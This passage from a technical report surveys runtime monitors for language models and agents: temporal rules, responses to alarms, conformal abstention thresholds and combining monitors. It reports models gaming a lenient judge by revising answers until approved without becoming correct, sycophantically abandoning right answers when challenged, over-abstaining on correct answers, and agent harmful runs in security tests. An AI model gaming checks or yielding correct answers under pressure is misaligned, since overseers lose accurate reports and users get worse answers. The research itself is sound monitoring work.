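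An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent harm. In 52% of AgentDojo's harmful runs, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful action. In another 18%, the alarm came at that action, when a checkpoint could still have blocked it. In the remaining 30%, no rule raised an alarm.

The harmful runs came from security tests, so the rates may differ for ordinary mistakes. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) provides some evidence about ordinary mistakes. When the researchers switched two of a system's three agents to smaller models, the agents called tools in the wrong order and failed to hand work over properly, and temporal rules flagged these errors.

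### Rules that need more than order

Temporal rules of this kind cannot express some limits a company might want, such as a limit on the error rate over a moving window ("at most 2% of the answers in the past hour may be wrong"). The operators test whether events happened and in what order, but they do not count events or calculate percentages. A very long formula could encode the limit for a fixed number of answers, but an hour can contain any number, so no single formula built from these operators covers every case.

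Some extensions help with simpler limits. Metric temporal logic adds time bounds, so a rule can require consent within the past 24 hours, provided the log records the time of each event. ContrAgent keeps running totals outside the formula, which lets a rule limit the number of refunds in a session. For calculations such as averages and rates, Kekatos and colleagues point to languages designed for streams of numbers, such as TeSSLa and RTLola. An error-rate monitor written in one of these languages would still need another method to determine which answers were wrong.

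Temporal logic also cannot determine what a message means. A rule can require a chatbot to give a warning before it recommends a medicine, but whether a particular sentence counts as an adequate warning depends on the person or model that labels it.

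## What to do when a monitor raises an alarm

After an alarm, a person or program has to generate a new answer, look for evidence, have the model revise its work, withhold the answer, or pass it to someone for review. The best choice depends largely on how likely the alarm is to be correct.

### How often alarms are correct

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 2% of them are wrong. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 160 of the 200 wrong answers and 490 of the 9,800 right ones, so only about a quarter of its 650 alarms are correct. If 20% of the answers are wrong, the same monitor flags 1,600 wrong answers and 400 right ones, and 80% of its alarms are correct.

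Error rates can differ even more than this between uses of the same model. In Cherif's benchmark, four small models got 2.5% of commonsense questions and 93% of TruthfulQA questions wrong. With the monitor above, about 29% of alarms would be correct on the commonsense questions and more than 99% on TruthfulQA.

The best alarm threshold changes too. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 in staff time and a missed error costs $10.

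| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost if 2% are wrong | Cost if 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 1% | $1,098 | $10,080 |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | $890 | $4,400 |
| Low | 95% | 20% | $2,060 | $2,600 |

With these costs, the medium threshold is the best choice when errors are rare, but the low one is better once more than 1 in 11 answers is wrong. Operators therefore need to label a sample of their own model's answers to estimate its error rate before they choose a threshold.

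### Generating another answer

The simplest response to an alarm is to run the model again. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples several answers and returns the most common one. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) traces the method to a 2022 paper that reported significant gains in mathematics and commonsense reasoning.

Voting makes the model more likely to return its usual answer, even when that answer is wrong. If samples are independent and each is right with probability 0.7, at least three of five are right about 84% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, that falls to 16%. In the Suez Canal example, where seven of ten samples gave 1869, a vote would replace a stray "1896" with the right year. If all ten had given 1859, the vote would still return that wrong year.

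A program could also regenerate the answer until one passes the monitor, but each retry is another chance for the monitor to miss an error. If the model is wrong every time and the monitor independently catches each wrong answer with probability 0.8, the probability that a wrong answer passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

### Asking the model to reconsider

A challenge such as "Are you sure?" can make a model correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for the net effect. Let a be the share of answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is

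(1 − a)c − ak

so a challenge helps only if a is less than c / (c + k).

Lee tested this on multiple-choice questions with four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. When Qwen3-4B had 1,024 tokens for its reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% and abandoned 8.4%, and its accuracy did not change significantly.

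The rule shows why it is better to challenge only flagged answers than every answer. At the longer reply's rates, challenging all 10,000 answers in the 2% example would repair about 86 and break about 1,333. Challenging only the 650 flagged answers would repair 69 and break 67, so it is hardly worth doing. If 20% of the answers were wrong, challenging the flagged ones would repair 691 and break 54. These are rough estimates, because a model may respond differently on the questions that trigger alarms.

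The risk also depends heavily on the model and the wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers across seven tasks after a challenge. Saadat and Nemzer tested four later models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions.

| Model | Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
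| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
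| Llama 4 Scout | "Are you sure?" | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | "You are wrong!" | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

According to Lee's rule, asking GPT-5.2 "Are you sure?" would help only if fewer than about 14% of the flagged answers were right. The results also suggest that an automatic message should not say that the answer is wrong when most alarms are false.

Models do better when they redo the work. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenged models on arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies when unchallenged and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Of these recalculated replies, 85% to 94% ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating, and when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it gave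 up right answers more often than wrong ones.

Whether revision helps also depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review and revise their own answers without outside information. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. There, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average, and at most 2.1% of answers went from right to wrong. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy barely changed. The researchers did not test whether a majority vote would have improved accuracy as much as revision did.

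The errors that stronger models make may be harder for them to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy on mathematics problems corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8%. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some models also fail to correct errors in their own text that they correct when the same text comes from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that adding the single word "Wait" after the faulty text reduced this gap by 89% on average. So the models could often correct the errors but did not do so without a prompt.

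### Supplying evidence

Feedback from outside the model can supply facts the model lacks. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction methods using outside sources gave steadier results than those relying on the model alone. However, more feedback is not always better. In Li's experiment, all three models did worse when they received hints about where their errors were.

The most important factor in repairing an error is whether the evidence given to the model contains the answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied factual errors that remained after a model had answered a second time. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 such errors. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, repaired two of them, and a fresh chat repaired none. Supplying the correct answer repaired 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Tran's repeated request asked for a brief answer and discouraged changes unless the model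 was sure of a mistake, so these results do not rule out gains from longer reasoning.

Tran then gave four models one retrieved sentence each time. When the sentence contained the answer, it repaired 67% to 76% of the persistent errors. The best-ranked sentence without the answer repaired only 2% to 12%, and it also made the models abandon 22% to 70% of their correct answers. The top result from ordinary search contained the answer for only 111 of 441 errors.

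Discarding retrieved sentences that lack the correct answer would help, but a monitor usually has no access to that answer. When Tran instead filtered passages by whether they contained the model's own answer, retrieval repaired only 2% to 12% of errors.

### Repairs based on logical feedback

A logic-based monitor can return more than an alarm. ARc, for example, supplies two contrasting cases with a Satisfiable finding. An and colleagues gave ARc's findings to a language model and had it revise answers about the policies of six businesses. After three rounds, the share of answers that ARc rated Valid had risen from 9% to 46%.

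Success depended on the original finding. The table shows how many answers became Valid within five rounds.

| Original finding | Became Valid |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

An and colleagues found that when ARc could not translate the text or its translations disagreed, changing the policy model worked better than rewriting the answer. An Impossible finding may also come from a flaw in the rules, as it did with the missing exception in Ryanair's refund policy.

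These figures measure approval by ARc, not correctness. A separate test on ConditionalQA-logic shows how much the two can differ. The researchers used several checkers in turn to guide up to ten revisions, then counted how many of 14 unanswerable questions ended with an approved answer.

| Checker guiding the revisions | Approved at first | Approved after ten rounds | Unanswerable questions approved |
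|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Model judge, three verdicts | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| Model judge, one verdict | 42.0% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |

A model that revises against a lenient judge can thus learn within a few rounds what the judge will accept without getting closer to a correct answer. ARc was much more resistant to this, but the reported figures imply that the three-verdict judge rejected about 43% of the revised answers that ARc approved. That judge also withholds approval from many valid answers, so the disagreement does not show whether it or ARc was right.

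*VeriCoT* lets us compare passing a check with being right. When a chain of reasoning failed the check, the model received the formulas, the added premises and the errors, and rewrote its reasoning. The share of chains that passed rose by an average of 46% in relative terms. The table shows results for the version without a model judge.

| Test set | Passed before | Passed after | Right answers before | Right answers after |
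|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 60.1% | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 33.4% | 81.4% | 82.0% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 25.2% | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The percentages correspond to about seven fewer right answers on the logic puzzles, two more on biomedicine and five more on tax law. On the logic puzzles, a pass also became weaker evidence of a right answer, as the accuracy of chains that passed fell from 94.1% to 90.1%. The revisions may still have made the reasoning sounder or easier to follow.

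### Declining to answer

Abstaining avoids wrong answers but also withholds some right ones. Letting the model decide when to abstain can withhold many right answers. When Tran invited Qwen2.5-7B to abstain if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of its persistent errors but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly.

A monitor can instead abstain whenever its score passes a threshold, which conformal prediction can help set. The original method returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This suits a fixed list of options but not free text, where one correct answer can have many wordings. Newer methods therefore determine only whether to accept a single answer.

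Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, present a closely related method that works with any uncertainty score:

1. Run the model on a set of questions with known answers, record the uncertainty score of each output, and label it right or wrong.
2. Fix a list of K possible thresholds in advance.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted outputs, n, and calculate the share of them that are wrong.
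4. Add a safety margin, because a limited sample may look better than the true error rate.
5. Choose the threshold that accepts the most outputs while keeping this upper bound at or below the target α.

With the simpler of their two margins, the upper bound is

(wrong outputs accepted / n) + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. Suppose the target is 10%, δ is 5%, and there are ten thresholds, three of which give these results.

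| Outputs accepted | Wrong | Error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,200 | 66 | 5.5% | 10.2% |

The method chooses the threshold that accepts 1,000 outputs. With at least 95% confidence, no more than 10% of the future answers it accepts will be wrong. The other margin, an exact calculation for proportions, gives about 7.5% for the last row and would also allow that row's threshold. The simple margin needs a lot of labeled data, at least 1,060 accepted outputs for a 5% target even if none of them is wrong.

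Dividing δ by K accounts for the chance that one of many thresholds looks safe by luck. The paper's pseudocode omits this correction and takes its thresholds from the labeled examples, so the proof does not cover the pseudocode. Anyone using the method should follow the proof rather than the pseudocode.

Checking which error rate a guarantee covers is also important. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some methods limit the probability that the system answers and is wrong, rather than the error rate among its answers. A system that answers only 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong still meets a 5% limit on the probability of answering and being wrong. ARc's soundness score has the same weakness.

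### When the examples no longer match

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the labeled examples. Suppose 90% of the accepted examples are general questions with a 2% error rate and 10% are tax questions with a 30% error rate, so the overall error rate is 4.8%. If tax questions later make up half of the accepted answers, the overall rate rises to 16%, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed.

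Researchers have developed partial remedies. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that when the mix of groups in artificial data changed, its methods kept their guarantee and the standard method did not. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to labeled examples whose embeddings resemble those of the new questions, which brought coverage on MMLU closer to the promised level.

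Similarity cannot help when the correct answer changes but the question does not. For example, old labels became wrong when the British deposit limit rose. Revising answers until their scores fall below the threshold also breaks the assumption, because the labeled examples were first attempts.

### Blocking and human review

Human review is worth its cost when the alarm is likely enough to be correct. Reviewers read about four flagged answers for each error they find in the 2% example, compared with 1.25 in the 20% example. If a review costs $5, a wrong answer costs $100, and reviewers always recognize an error, review pays off when more than 5% of alarms are correct.

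Reviewers do not always recognize errors, as the low human score on the medical benchmark showed, so they need the evidence behind an alarm as well as the answer.

Blocking makes most sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, when the monitor cannot steer the agent to a permitted action the way Agent-C does.

### Combining monitors

Two monitors can catch more errors than one if the system raises an alarm when either fires. The RvLLM railway test used this rule to combine the model's verdict with the monitor's. It also adds false alarms. For independent monitors with detection rates D₁ and D₂, the combined detection rate is

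1 − (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)

and the same formula applies to their false alarm rates. Requiring both to fire multiplies the rates instead. The table shows the effect for two monitors that each have an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, on 10,000 answers of which 2% are wrong.

| Alarm rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
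| One monitor | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Either fires | 96% | 9.75% | 192 | 956 | 17% |
| Both fire | 64% | 0.25% | 128 | 25 | 84% |

An operator could combine the two rules, for example by blocking an answer when both monitors raise an alarm and sending it for review when only one does.

Real monitors are rarely independent, because some errors are hard for all of them to detect. If two monitors each detect 80% of errors, but the second catches only 30% of those the first misses, together they detect 86%, rather than the 96% expected if they were independent. If the second misses every error that the first misses, it detects no additional errors.

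The results from An and colleagues show how strong this dependence can be. A single model judge wrongly approved 35 of 558 faulty answers, and requiring three verdicts to agree still let through 30. If the verdicts had been independent, each with the single judge's error rate, fewer than one faulty answer would have passed on average. Requiring agreement also reduced the number of valid answers approved from 400 to 366.

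Monitors that use different information, such as repeated samples, documents and expert rules, are more likely to make different mistakes. Operators still need to measure whether a particular pair complements each other, by counting the errors that both monitors miss on the same labeled answers.
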